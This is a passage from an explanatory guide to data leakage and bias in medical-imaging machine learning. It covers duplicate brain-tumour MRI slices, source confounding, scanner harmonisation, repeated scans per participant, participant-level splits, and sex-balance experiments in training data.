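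Arithmetic explains part of this. A network that classifies 95% of the 1,600 test slices correctly gets 1,520 right. Even if it got all 460 copies right only by memorizing them, it also got 1,060 of the other 1,140 right, which is 93%. Removing the copies could therefore lower the score of a network this accurate by at most about two percentage points.

Vangala and colleagues suggest other reasons. The copied slices may be no easier than the rest, the training may have been too short for the networks to memorise single images, or the task may be so easy that memorising adds nothing. They mapped how much each part of an image contributed to the networks' predictions. Areas outside the brain made up about 29% of the contribution for copied slices and 28% for the others, which gives no sign of memorisation. They also tried to measure how hard the copied slices were, using two models that had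 never seen the collection, but the slices were easier than the rest for one model and harder for the other.

Removing the copies left the other two faults in place. Most of the remaining traceable slices still came from patients in the training set, and the source still predicted the diagnosis. A score that stays the same after one repair gives no information about faults the repair did not address.

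Asare removed more test slices, using a newer release of Nickparvar and a looser threshold for near-copies. Asare excluded the 36% of test slices that had near-copies, along with every slice from a figshare patient who was in the training folder, which left 773 slices. The accuracy of six networks fell from between 94.5% and 95.6% to between 90.3% and 91.7%. Leakage cannot explain all of the drop, because the exclusions removed nearly all the figshare slices, which were the easiest for the networks. Removing every figshare slice and nothing else would lower the best network's accuracy from 95.6% to 94.6%.

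Even a collection with a different name and country of origin can fail as an external test. Asare chose BDNeuro-MRI, which its publishers describe as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, and found that 72% of its 5,941 images were near-copies of images in Nickparvar. On the remaining 1,675 images, the accuracy of the six networks ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, although they had been about one point apart on the official test set.

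### When the source gives away the diagnosis

Asare also traced each Nickparvar slice to its likely origin by perceptual hash. The counts below combine the three types of tumour.

| Origin | Training, tumour | Training, no tumour | Test, tumour | Test, no tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figshare | 1,815 | 0 | 305 | 0 |
| SARTAJ | 445 | 187 | 163 | 9 |
| Br35H | 87 | 1,229 | 96 | 391 |
| No match found | 1,853 | 0 | 636 | 0 |
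| Total | 4,200 | 1,416 | 1,200 | 400 |

A program given only the source of each slice could learn from the training data to call a slice healthy if it comes from Br35H. On the test set, this rule would correctly label 391 of 400 healthy slices and 1,104 of 1,200 tumour slices, for a balanced accuracy of 95%. Vangala and colleagues measured a close result using file headers. Their best network scored 0.989 on the same two-way task, and ResNet-50 scored 0.967, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish a network that recognises tumours from one that recognises where an image came from.

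The networks receive only pixels at a fixed size, not file headers, so the 0.959 shows how closely the source follows the diagnosis, not that any network used the source. Asare found that blacking out everything except the brain lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points, while blacking out the brain lowered it to between 26% and 40%, where guessing gives 25%. The networks therefore relied mostly on the brain, but the brain's pixels also carry traces of the scanner. Using only the networks' internal features for tumour slices, Asare could tell figshare from SARTAJ with 82% to 86% accuracy, where always guessing the larger group gives 71%.

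Clinical data can have the same fault, for example when severe cases come from a cancer clinic and mild ones from a general hospital. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and reports that data-sharing sites such as Kaggle often drop the patient identifiers and scanner details that would let a team notice the problem.

### Scanner effects and statistical harmonisation

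The scanner affects how an ordinary MRI image looks because brightness has no fixed unit. It depends on the magnet strength, the manufacturer, the coil around the head and the scan settings. Sharpness and distortion also vary, so software can report slightly different brain volumes for the same person on two machines.

Statistical harmonisation tries to remove these differences. The best-known method is ComBat, which statisticians first developed for genetic data. For each measurement, such as the volume of a brain region, it assumes that

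measurement = average + effects of age, sex and diagnosis + shift of the source + spread of the source × noise

ComBat estimates each source's shift and spread, then subtracts the shift and rescales by the spread. It makes the estimates for small sources more stable by pooling information across many brain measurements. The analyst has to list the traits whose effects ComBat should keep. If a trait that differs between sources is not on the list, ComBat removes its effect along with the source's.

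In an invented example, two hospitals measure the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. At both hospitals it is 0.8 ml smaller in patients than in controls, and the scanner at hospital B adds 0.2 ml to every measurement.

| | Patients | Controls | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 people, 6.0 ml | 20 people, 6.8 ml | 6.16 ml |
| Hospital B | 20 people, 6.2 ml | 80 people, 7.0 ml | 6.84 ml |

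If the team simply pools the data, patients average 6.04 ml and controls 6.96 ml. The difference of 0.92 ml is too large because most controls came from the scanner that gives higher readings. If the team instead shifts both hospitals to the same overall average without accounting for diagnosis, the difference falls to 0.51 ml, losing more than a third of the real effect. A model that includes diagnosis compares patients with controls within each hospital and recovers both the real difference of 0.8 ml and the scanner difference of 0.2 ml.

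If hospital A had scanned only patients and hospital B only controls, the averages would be 6.0 and 7.0 ml, and no one could tell from the data how much of the 1 ml gap came from the disease and how much from the scanner. Matching the hospitals' averages would remove the whole gap, including any part caused by the disease. Age raises the same problem. If one study scans only teenagers and another only people over 60, no method can separate the effect of the scanner from that of ageing without further information.

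Including the diagnosis also creates a problem for new patients, whose diagnosis is unknown and so cannot be used to harmonise their scans. The team should estimate the shifts from the training set alone, because fitting the harmonisation to the whole data set before the split leaks information from the test set into training. A new hospital will need some scans of its own before anyone can estimate its shift. ComBat also usually adjusts measurements, whereas a CNN takes the image itself as input, and traces of the scanner can remain in the pixels after the brightness has been evened out.

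Designing the data set well protects against bias better than any later correction. Every source should supply both patients and controls, in similar proportions and, where possible, in each age band and sex. Merging hospital patients with UK Biobank controls breaks this rule completely. Pooling the phases of ADNI breaks it partly, because the early phases had more people with dementia and used older scanners. If a collection holds only healthy people, the team can leave it out of the diagnostic training set and look for controls at the hospitals that supplied the patients.

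Two checks show whether the rule has worked. The first is the classifier without anatomy, which Vangala and colleagues recommend most strongly because their own experiment had shown that searching for copies alone does not reveal whether a benchmark is sound. The classifier takes minutes to run and needs no special hardware. For three-dimensional scans, its inputs could be the voxel size, image dimensions, magnet strength and source name. The second check is to calculate the AUC separately within each source. A model that relied only on the source would score 0.5 there, since the source is the same for everyone. Where a source has no controls, as with figshare, the team cannot calculate the AUC or tell from that source whether the model recognises the disease.

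### Scans that a pretrained model has already seen

A team that starts from a pretrained model can merge data without noticing. In self-supervised pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled scans, for example by filling in parts of a scan that have been hidden. The team then trains it further on a smaller labelled set. If the pretraining scans included people from the team's test set, splitting the labelled data by participant does not keep the training and test participants separate.

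*A large-scale heterogeneous 3D magnetic resonance brain imaging dataset for self-supervised learning* (Cerri, Munk and colleagues, 2025) describes FOMO260K, a collection of 260,927 scans from 910 public sources, 884 of them on the sharing platform OpenNeuro. It grew from an earlier release called FOMO45K. The stated total of 55,378 participants is the sum of the counts for the separate sources, so anyone who took part in two of them is counted twice. Some repeats are likely, because the collection includes tumour scans from both the BraTS challenges and the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, and the Decathlon took its brain-tumour scans from earlier rounds of BraTS.

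Different pools of scans can overlap. FOMO260K contains nearly all of OpenMind, another pretraining collection with 114,000 scans. It also shares studies with the archive of Li and colleagues, such as the Dallas Lifespan Brain Study. A team could easily test a model on one of these studies without knowing that the model had already trained on it.

Pretraining and test data can overlap heavily in research on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) compares the pretraining data of several models with the data sets later used to test them. The available version of one model, BIOT, was trained on 20 of the 24 case folders in a later test, including their labels, and those folders held 88.6% of the test samples. Every available version of another model, LaBraM, was trained on one of the test collections. The paper distinguishes this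 overlap from pretraining on different recordings of the same type, which gives a model a real advantage and is not leakage.

Pretraining without labels should do less harm than this, because the model never sees the diagnosis. It could still learn features that suit the people in the test set better than they suit strangers. The gains from pretraining are often small enough for this advantage to matter. Cerri and colleagues found that pretraining improved a model's outlines of lesions and brain structures by 0.3 to 1.5 points on five data sets, using the Dice score, which rates the overlap between two outlines from 0 to 100.

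FOMO260K comes with a file that links each scan to its original source, so a team can check whether its test data are in the pool. The team should also search for repeated people, since a participant may have joined a listed study under another identifier. If the pretraining data are not public, the safest test set is scans that a hospital took after the model's release and has never shared.

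## Handling several scans of the same participant

When a training set includes repeated scans, a person with 20 scans has 20 times the influence of a person with one, so the model learns from a different mix of people than the participant table shows. Repeated scans also cause data leakage if one person's scans fall in both the training and test sets. A team has to fix these problems separately, by weighting the scans correctly and by keeping all of a person's scans in the same set.

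### How repeated scans distort the training data

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 participants, 90 have one scan each, and half of these are men. The other ten have 20 scans each, and nine of these are men. Men make up 54% of the participants but supply 225 of the 290 scans, or 78%. An auditor who counted participants would find the sexes nearly balanced, but the model would be trained on more than three scans of men for every scan of a woman.

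A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of equally weighted people that such a data set is worth. If person i has m_i scans,

effective number of people = (Σ m_i)² / Σ m_i²

Suppose a training set has 290 scans, with one scan each from 90 people and 20 scans each from another 10. If scans of the same person are nearly identical, the effective sample size is 290² / (90 × 1² + 10 × 20²) = 84,100 / 4,090, or about 21. An average over these 290 scans is then about as reliable as an average over 21 people with one scan each.

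Kish's formula treats all scans of one person as identical. In practice they differ a little, and a second formula allows for this. If n people have m scans each, and r is the correlation between two scans of the same person,

effective number of scans = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 300 people have three scans each, and scans of the same person have a correlation of r = 0.9, the 900 scans are equivalent to 900 / 2.8, or about 321, independent scans. The 600 extra scans therefore add about as much as scanning 21 new people once each. Ten scans per person would raise the total only to about 330, and more scans could not raise it above n/r, or about 333, where n is the number of people. If r were 0.5, three scans per person would be equivalent to 450 independent scans.

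The two formulas are special cases of one, which allows for both unequal counts and imperfect correlation:

effective number = (Σ m_i)² / Σ m_i(1 + (m_i − 1)r)

In the example of 100 people, r = 0.9 gives about 23 instead of 21. All three formulas describe the precision of an average, but a neural network learns something more complicated, so they are only a rough guide to how much the extra scans help. r also depends on the feature. A person's skull shape hardly changes between visits, while the blur from head movement may differ completely.

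Repeated scans can change the balance of diagnoses as well as of the sexes. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) used 336 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's disease and 330 healthy ones in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*. The healthy participants had 1,830 scans, about 5.5 each, while those with the disease had 1,106, about 3.3 each. People with Alzheimer's disease were 50% of the participants but only 38% of the scans. A model trained on all the scans with equal weight would tend to classify people as healthy more often than the participant counts justify.

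### Choosing how much each person counts

A team can limit the influence of people with many scans by keeping one scan per person, capping the number of scans per person, weighting each scan by 1/m (where m is that person's number of scans), or drawing participants at random and then drawing one scan from each. The table shows each method applied to the 100 invented participants, with a cap of three scans.

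| Choice | Scans in one pass through the data | Men's share of the total weight | Effective number of people (Kish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan counts equally | 290 | 78% | 21 |
| At most three scans each | 120 | 60% | 80 |
| One scan each | 100 | 54% | 100 |
| Every scan, weighted 1/m | 290 | 54% | 100 |
| Draw a participant, then a scan | 100, different each time | 54% | 100 |

Keeping one scan per participant is the simplest choice and the easiest to report. It suits collections where the number of scans per person is extremely uneven, such as a chest X-ray collection in which Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues found between 1 and 184 images per patient (*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, 2023). The team must choose which scan to keep. The first visit usually shows an earlier stage of disease than the last, so it is better if doctors will use the model on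 people who have just come to the clinic. A random choice gives a mixture of stages.

A cap on scans per person keeps some of the variation between visits, but people with several scans still count for more. Weighting each scan by 1/m, where m is the person's number of scans, counts everyone equally and uses every scan. But it can make training erratic, because a network learns from small batches of scans. In a batch of 16 scans from the example, about 11 would come from the ten people with 20 scans each. Each of those scans would have a weight of only 0.05, so the other five would determine almost the whole update.

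Drawing participants first avoids this, because every scan in the batch has full weight. Over 20 passes through the data, the model would still train on about 13 of the 20 scans from each of the ten people. One pass now covers 100 scans instead of 290, so the team should set the length of training by the number of updates, not passes. Drawing participants first is the best choice for most brain data with repeated scans, and using one scan per person is a good fallback.

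Giving each person equal weight is close to ideal only when r is high. The most precise average gives a person with m scans a weight proportional to m / (1 + (m − 1)r). At r = 0.9, someone with 20 scans should count 1.1 times as much as someone with one scan, and at r = 0.3, three times as much. Few teams know r for the features their network will learn, and equal weights have the advantage of making the training data match the participant table from the audit. If that table does not match the target population, equal weights will preserve the mismatch.

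### When repeated scans help

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on extra visits improves a model. They trained several kinds of model to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, first on each ADNI participant's first scan and then on all visits, which gave more than four times as many scans. They tested the models on 200 ADNI participants kept out of all training, and on AIBL and OASIS. The table gives the balanced accuracy, first for training on first scans and then for training on all visits. The support vector machine in the last row is an older method that draws a boundary between two groups, here using grey matter maps.

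| Model | ADNI test set | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D CNN, whole brain | 0.82, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| 3D CNN, region around the hippocampus | 0.89, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.69, 0.73 |
| 3D CNNs, one for each block of the brain | 0.81, 0.86 | 0.81, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.71 |
| 2D CNN, slices | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.65, 0.61 |
| Support vector machine | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.70, 0.71 |

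The extra scans raised the score in seven of the 15 comparisons and lowered it in eight. This fits the formula, since at r = 0.9 an average of 4.4 scans per person would raise the effective sample size by at most about 8%. Wen and colleagues point out that the extra scans came from the same people, so they added little variety in anatomy. Later visits also show more advanced disease, while the test scans came from first visits. Wen and colleagues trained each version only once on each division of the data, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

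Repeated scans are more useful in some other situations. If participants return after a hospital replaces its scanner, the training set includes the same brains scanned on two machines, which can help the model learn to ignore differences between scanners. If a person develops dementia during the study, the scans from before and after show the effect of the disease with sex and skull shape held constant. Repeated scans are also essential when the task is to measure change. In a very small subgroup, the little extra information from rescanning the same people may be all that a team can get.

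Some teams enlarge their training sets with scans from repeated visits instead of the usual artificially rotated and distorted copies. In *A deep learning MRI approach outperforms other biomarkers of prodromal Alzheimer's disease*, Feng, Provenzano and Small (2022) used 975 scans from people with Alzheimer's dementia and 1,943 from healthy people, split by participant. Their model reached an AUC of 0.973 on its test set. This shows that a model can perform well when repeated visits are combined with a sound split, but they did not report a version trained on one scan per participant, so it is unclear how much the extra visits contributed.

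### What happens when a person is in both sets

Splitting scans at random almost guarantees that some participants will be in both the training and test sets. If a team puts 80% of scans in the training set, a test scan from someone with two scans has an 80% chance that the other one is in the training set. With three scans per person, the chance of at least one match is 96%, and with four it is 99%. If the team splits by slice, a match is practically certain, because one scan can supply more than a hundred slices.

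The overlap helps the model because a person's diagnosis is usually the same in all their scans. A network that has memorised the folds of one participant's brain and the label can correctly classify another slice of that brain without using any sign of disease. Wen and colleagues, like many researchers, excluded ADNI participants who moved between healthy and ill. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also means that a participant's identity fully determines their diagnosis.

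When the data were deliberately split by slice, so that slices from one participant could appear in both the training and validation sets, a network trained on 2D slices reached a balanced accuracy of 1.00 on the validation set in all five repetitions. The same network reached 0.79 with a participant-level split. On people it had never seen, the version with the leak scored 0.75 in ADNI, 0.80 in AIBL and 0.68 in OASIS, while the version without it scored 0.76, 0.76 and 0.65. The leak therefore inflated the validation score but made little difference to accuracy on new people.

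A team choosing by validation score would have picked the slice network, which was affected by data leakage and scored 1.00, over the hippocampus network, which scored 0.88. But the slice network did worse on new ADNI participants, scoring 0.75 to the hippocampus network's 0.89.

Leaks like this are common in published work. Wen and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that used CNNs to classify Alzheimer's disease from MRI. They found a clear leak in six, and ten more described their methods too vaguely to rule one out. Together these make up exactly half of the studies, although Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that more than half may have had a leak. They identified four causes. Some teams split the data by scan or slice instead of by participant. Some made altered copies of the images before splitting, so versions of one image could land in both the training and test sets. Some reused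 a network from an earlier task whose training participants might be in the new test set. Others used the test set to tune the model.

### Experiments that measured the gain

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained three 2D networks to tell patients from healthy people, once with the data split by participant and once with it split by slice. They used 200 people each from OASIS, ADNI and PPMI, a Parkinson's disease collection. They also used data from 34 people at a hospital in Versilia, Italy, and a 34-person sample that they drew ten times from the OASIS group. In a further test, they gave each of the 200 OASIS participants a random diagnosis. The table averages the three networks' accuracy on test slices.

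| Data set | Split by participant | Split by slice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 200 people, Alzheimer's disease | 68.4% | 95.8% | 27.4 |
| OASIS, 200 people, Alzheimer's disease | 67.0% | 96.7% | 29.7 |
| OASIS, 34 people, Alzheimer's disease | 55.4% | 99.2% | 43.8 |
| PPMI, 200 people, Parkinson's disease | 47.7% | 94.8% | 47.1 |
| Versilia, 34 people, Parkinson's disease | 49.4% | 95.5% | 46.1 |
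| OASIS, 200 people, random diagnoses | 51.1% | 94.8% | 43.7 |

Yagis and colleagues report gains of 29 to 55 points in their abstract, but the range across all the networks and data sets was 25 to 55.

The most telling test used randomly assigned diagnoses, which nothing in the brain scans could predict. The networks did no better than chance when the data were split by participant, but their accuracy was 94% to 96% when the data were split by slice, which was possible only by recognising the people. Recognition probably also explains most of the Parkinson's results, where the networks found no usable sign of disease in new participants.

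The gains might have been smaller with better training. The networks often reached 100% accuracy on their training data but far less on new people, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that reducing this overfitting could have raised the scores under the participant-level split. This possible improvement would not explain the results with random labels, where no amount of tuning can raise accuracy on new people above 50%.

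In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller overlap in simpler models. They used functional MRI, which records brain activity over time, to measure how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. Their main model was ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small. It predicted age, attention problems and the score on a reasoning test in four datasets of children, adolescents and young adults.

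To imitate an accidental duplication, the team copied 5%, 10% or 20% of the participants and added the copies to the data. It then used cross-validation, in which the data are divided into parts and each part takes a turn as the test set. In a collection of about 600 young people, the correlation between predicted and true values rose at all three levels. The increases at 20% were as follows:

| Predicted trait | Correlation without copies | Increase with 20% copies |
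|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.28 |

A model that could not predict attention problems thus appeared to predict them moderately well. Duplicating the scans of 20% of participants affects more than 20% of the test data. With 1,000 original scans and 200 copies, 400 of the 1,200 scans belong to an identical pair. In five-fold cross-validation, the two scans in a pair fall in different folds 80% of the time, so about 27% of the test scans have a copy in the training data.

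These were exact copies, so they do not show the effect of a second visit a year later. An experiment by Bäckström and colleagues, described by Wen and colleagues, is a better guide. In a collection with repeated visits, splitting by image gave accuracy about eight points higher than splitting by participant.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also tested the effect of putting members of one family in both the training and test sets. This hardly changed the results in the full collections, where most participants had no relatives in the data, but it raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04 in a group made up entirely of twins. Fitting the scanner harmonisation to the whole data set before the split changed the correlation by 0.01 at most. These studies had already standardised their scanning across sites, but Rosenblatt and colleagues expect a large effect if patients and controls come from different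 sites.

### A smaller gain with an unclear cause

A person can also be in both sets when neighbouring slices of their tumour are split between them. Li and Oluwadare measured the gain from this overlap in the figshare tumour collection, which contains no exact duplicates. They divided its 3,064 slices from 233 patients into five parts in two ways, keeping the size and mix of tumour types in each part the same. One division kept each patient in a single part, while the other mixed slices freely, which spread 224 patients over more than one part.

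Four CNNs had balanced accuracies of 92.5% to 94.6% when each patient's scans were all in either the training set or the test set. When a patient's scans could appear in both, the accuracies were 96.7% to 98.2%, with gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points. The overlap also made the networks' confidence scores look more reliable. For ResNet50, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3. A hospital that relied on those scores for new patients would trust them too much.

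Li and Oluwadare then tested whether the networks were recognising patients. They kept the test slices fixed and changed part of the training set, adding either other slices from the test patients or the same number of slices of the same tumour types from different patients. If recognition explained the gain, the networks should have scored higher with slices from the test patients. When slices from every eligible test patient were added, scores were 0.2 to 5.9 points higher across the two networks and two test sets, but only one of the four differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The benefit did not increase steadily with the share of test patients whose slices were added.

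The networks still reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 93% when Li and Oluwadare blacked out the tumour and left the rest of the image. Slices from one patient share a scanner and a tumour location as well as a brain, and the collection does not record which site each slice came from. The experiment therefore links patient overlap to a higher score but cannot show how much of the increase comes from recognising patients and how much from shared anatomy or scanner traces. Either way, the score overstates how well the networks would do on new patients.

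### The same leak in EEG

Researchers can easily put one person's EEG data in both the training and test sets by mistake, because they usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* reports 99.8% accuracy for detecting Alzheimer's disease when segments from one person could be in both sets. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* found that only eight of the studies it reviewed, or 22%, reported keeping all of a patient's samples in one set.

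The most detailed comparison comes from Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*. They examined 119 tests of models in 95 articles and found a leak in 74, no leak in 25 and too little information to tell in 20. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with a leak and 86% without one. That comparison mixes different models and data, so they also ran their own tests on three public data sets of 84, 28 and 77 people.

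Splitting by segment instead of by participant raised accuracy by 4 to 33 points, depending on the data set and the type of model. One of the models was REVE, a large network pretrained on many hours of EEG from other sources. Racz and Csukly used it, without retraining, to turn each segment into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers. Splitting by segment still added 13 to 29 points, so teams that use a pretrained model with a simple classifier need to split by participant, just as teams that train a network from the start do.

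Racz and Csukly also looked for the reason in the recordings and found that segments from one person resembled each other more than they resembled segments from other people with the same diagnosis. On a map of the segments by similarity, each person's segments formed a tight cluster, while patients and healthy people did not separate clearly. A classifier can therefore learn to identify a person more easily than to detect schizophrenia.

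### What the 2025 review adds

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025), the most recent broad review of the problem in Alzheimer's research, sorts 44 studies by their risk of data leakage.

| Risk of a leak | Studies | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 78.5% | 66–90% |
| Moderate | 11 | 91.3% | 85–96% |
| High | 6 | 97.1% | 95–99% |

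Only two of the 44 met all three of the review's criteria: a participant-level split, an external test, and control for confounders such as age, sex and scanner. Seven had an external test, and eight controlled fully for confounders.

The pattern fits the experiments but is weaker evidence than they are. The studies used different data, tasks and types of measurement, including EEG and speech, so some of the difference between the groups may have other causes. The review's clearest example is a fall from 94% to 66% in the work of Yagis and colleagues. Those figures are correct, but they come from one network on one data set (94.2% and 66.0% on the 200 OASIS participants). The same work contains 17 other comparisons, with gains as large as 55 points.

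Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The fall may be real, but the earlier figure is two studies out of three, which is too small a sample to establish it. Wen and colleagues had found 32 CNN studies by January 2019, so Young and colleagues' review covers only a small part of the early work, probably because its search terms included interpretable AI. The problem has not gone away. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, published in October 2026, lists nine earlier studies that sorted MRI scans into four stages of dementia and split them by slice. It found no statement about preventing leaks in any of them.

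### Why the gain ranges from 3 points to 55

Much of the variation is arithmetic. A model that is right 94% of the time on new people can gain at most six points from a leak, while a model that is guessing between two diagnoses can gain 50. It helps to ask what share of the honest model's errors disappears:

share of errors removed = gain / (100% − score with a participant-level split)

| Experiment | Split by participant | Leaky split | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
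|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Oluwadare, DenseNet121, tumour type | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 | 58% |
| Li and Oluwadare, ResNet50, tumour type | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 | 70% |
| Yagis and colleagues, ADNI, three networks | 68.4% | 95.8% | 27.4 | 87% |
| Racz and Csukly, REVE, 28 people | 73.1% | 98.3% | 25.2 | 94% |
| Racz and Csukly, CNN, 84 people | 81.3% | 85.3% | 4.0 | 22% |

By this measure, the leaks in the tumour and Alzheimer's data are much closer in size than the gains of 3 and 27 points suggest. The measure also explains why Rosenblatt and colleagues saw the largest increase for attention problems, which their model could not predict without the leak.

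The last row shows that arithmetic is not the whole explanation, and the number of samples per person probably matters too. In the data set of 84 people, each recording lasted one minute and was split into 12 five-second segments. In the data set of 28 people, each person contributed up to 144 segments, so the model had far more chances to learn each person's pattern. With the same CNN, the gain was 4 points in the data set of 84 people and 28 points in the data set of 28. The three data sets also differ in participants' ages and recording equipment, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

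Three other conditions make a leak worse:

- The samples are more alike. Neighbouring slices of one scan resemble each other more than scans from visits a year apart.
- The model can memorise more. When Rosenblatt and colleagues copied 20% of the participants, the correlation rose by up to 0.45 for a flexible non-linear model, 0.29 for ridge regression and 0.17 for a model that reduced each brain to a single number.
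- There are fewer people. With 34 people instead of 200, the networks of Yagis and colleagues did worse on new participants and slightly better on the leaky test.

No fixed correction can therefore turn a leaky score into an honest one. The team has to split the data properly and train again.

### How to split the data by participant

1. Give every scan, slice and segment the code of the person it came from. If a search for duplicates has linked two codes, merge them.
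2. Divide the list of people, before any other step, into training, validation and test sets. Keep the shares of diagnosis, sex, age band and source similar in each set, and put relatives in the same set. People have different numbers of scans, so the sets will not have exactly the planned number of scans. This does no harm.
3. Save the three lists and use them for every later experiment, including pretraining and any related task. Someone who is in the test set for predicting progression must not be in the training set for detecting dementia.
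4. Use only the training set to choose features, fit the harmonisation and set the brightness scale. Make altered copies of images only after the split.
5. In training, draw participants first and then one scan from each. In the validation and test sets, use one scan per person, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, or average the model's scores over all of a person's slices or scans and count the person once.
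6. Check by computer that no code is in more than one set.
7. Give every participant a random diagnosis, the same for all their scans, and run the whole process again. With two diagnoses, the balanced accuracy should be close to 50%. A much higher figure means that people or their copies are still crossing the split.

If the test set keeps several scans per person, the uncertainty must reflect the number of people. In the example of 300 people with three scans each, treating all 900 scans as independent would make the margin of error too small by a factor of about 1.7. Li and Oluwadare avoided this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated random samples from the data. They drew patients instead of slices and kept all the slices of each patient they drew.

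### How to spot a leak in a published paper

The first place to look for a leak between the training and test sets is the sentence that describes the split. "We randomly divided the images 80:20" almost always means a leak if people have more than one image, as does a table that gives the number of images but not the number of people. "Five-fold cross-validation" doesn't show whether there is a leak unless the paper specifies whether the folds were divided by image or by person.

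The order of the steps is also worth checking. If the paper describes rotating, flipping or selecting images before it describes the split, copies of the same image may be in both the training and test sets. Selecting features on the whole data set is just as serious. When Rosenblatt and colleagues did this deliberately, the correlation for attention problems rose from 0.01 to 0.48.

A reader can then compare the score with those of similar studies. In the studies where Wen and colleagues detected no leak, accuracy for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people ranged from 76% to 91%. A score of 98% or more from a few hundred people is suspicious, especially if training and test accuracy are nearly the same. However, the score alone cannot show whether there is a leak. One of the six studies with a clear leak reported only 86%, and Feng and colleagues reached their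 high AUC with a participant-level split.

An external test is more informative if its participants really are new. When Wen and colleagues deliberately introduced a leak, accuracy fell from 100% on their own data to about 75% on new people. A fall that large is a strong warning of leakage, but a smaller one may come from differences between the populations.

If the code is public, a reader can check whether it splits a list of people or a list of image files. Yagis and colleagues confirmed a leak this way in a paper that had reported 96% accuracy on 200 OASIS participants. On the same data, their versions of the network reached about 66% when split by participant and up to 97% when split by slice. Running the code can help even when the description is unclear. Wen and colleagues mention a study that reported 99% accuracy, while two later teams that used its code obtained 82%.

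If the code is not public, a reader can ask the authors for the participant IDs in each set. Some collections of ready-made slices have no such IDs, so nobody, including the authors, can show that the test participants were not also in the training set.

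## What changing the share of women and men in training does

Once each person counts equally and belongs to only one set, researchers can test how much the mix of women and men matters. They usually train the same model several times on training sets of the same size but with different shares of women, then measure its performance on women and men separately.

### The standard experiment

1. Set aside a test set with equal numbers of women and men, and keep it the same throughout.
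2. Fix the number of people in the training set and the share of them who are ill.
3. Build versions of the training set with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women, and train a model on each.
4. Calculate the AUC or balanced accuracy separately for women and men.
5. Repeat everything with new random splits, because a single run cannot separate the effect of the mix from luck.

The total size of the training set has to stay fixed because, in the formula from Rolf and colleagues, the error in a subgroup falls as the number of its own examples grows and as the total number of examples grows. If a team added 200 women to a training set of 200 men, the model could do better on women partly because it had trained on more brains. With a fixed total, every woman added replaces a man. The formula does not cover training sets with only one sex, because it gives an infinite error for the missing sex, while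 in practice a model trained only on men still works to some extent on women.

The slope for each sex is how much the model's score for that sex changes as the training mix changes. The gap is the difference between the two sexes' scores at any one mix. Either can occur without the other, as these invented AUCs show.

| Pattern | Women's AUC with 0%, 50% and 100% women in training | Men's AUC at the same mixes | Likely reading |
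|---|---|---|---|
| Lines cross | 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.86, 0.80 | The model needs examples of the sex it is tested on |
| Parallel lines | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.87, 0.87, 0.87 | The gap has a cause other than the mix |
| Both lines rise | 0.80, 0.83, 0.86 | 0.80, 0.83, 0.86 | Women's scans are more useful training examples for everyone |

### Chest X-rays, where the experiment began

The best-known version of this experiment, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020), found the first pattern. The researchers trained CNNs to detect 14 diseases in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Each split held 48,568 images. The male and female sets had the same number of images of each disease, so differences in disease frequency could not explain the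 results. The team repeated the experiment 20 times and confirmed the finding with two other network designs and a second collection, CheXpert.

Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was also true. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC across the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex. This fits diminishing returns from adding images, since half of the set is still more than 24,000 images.

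Weng and colleagues ran the experiment on the same two collections with one image per patient, choosing an image that showed the disease where possible. They trained models on sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women, using ten random splits. For most of the six diseases that the two collections share, changing the share of women did not change which sex the models did better on. In the NIH collection, the models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men than in women, even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, they detected it better in women.

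Weng and colleagues tested a popular explanation for such gaps, that breast tissue hides part of the lungs, by cropping the lower two fifths off every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. If anatomy caused the gap, it should also favour the same sex in both collections, but it did not.

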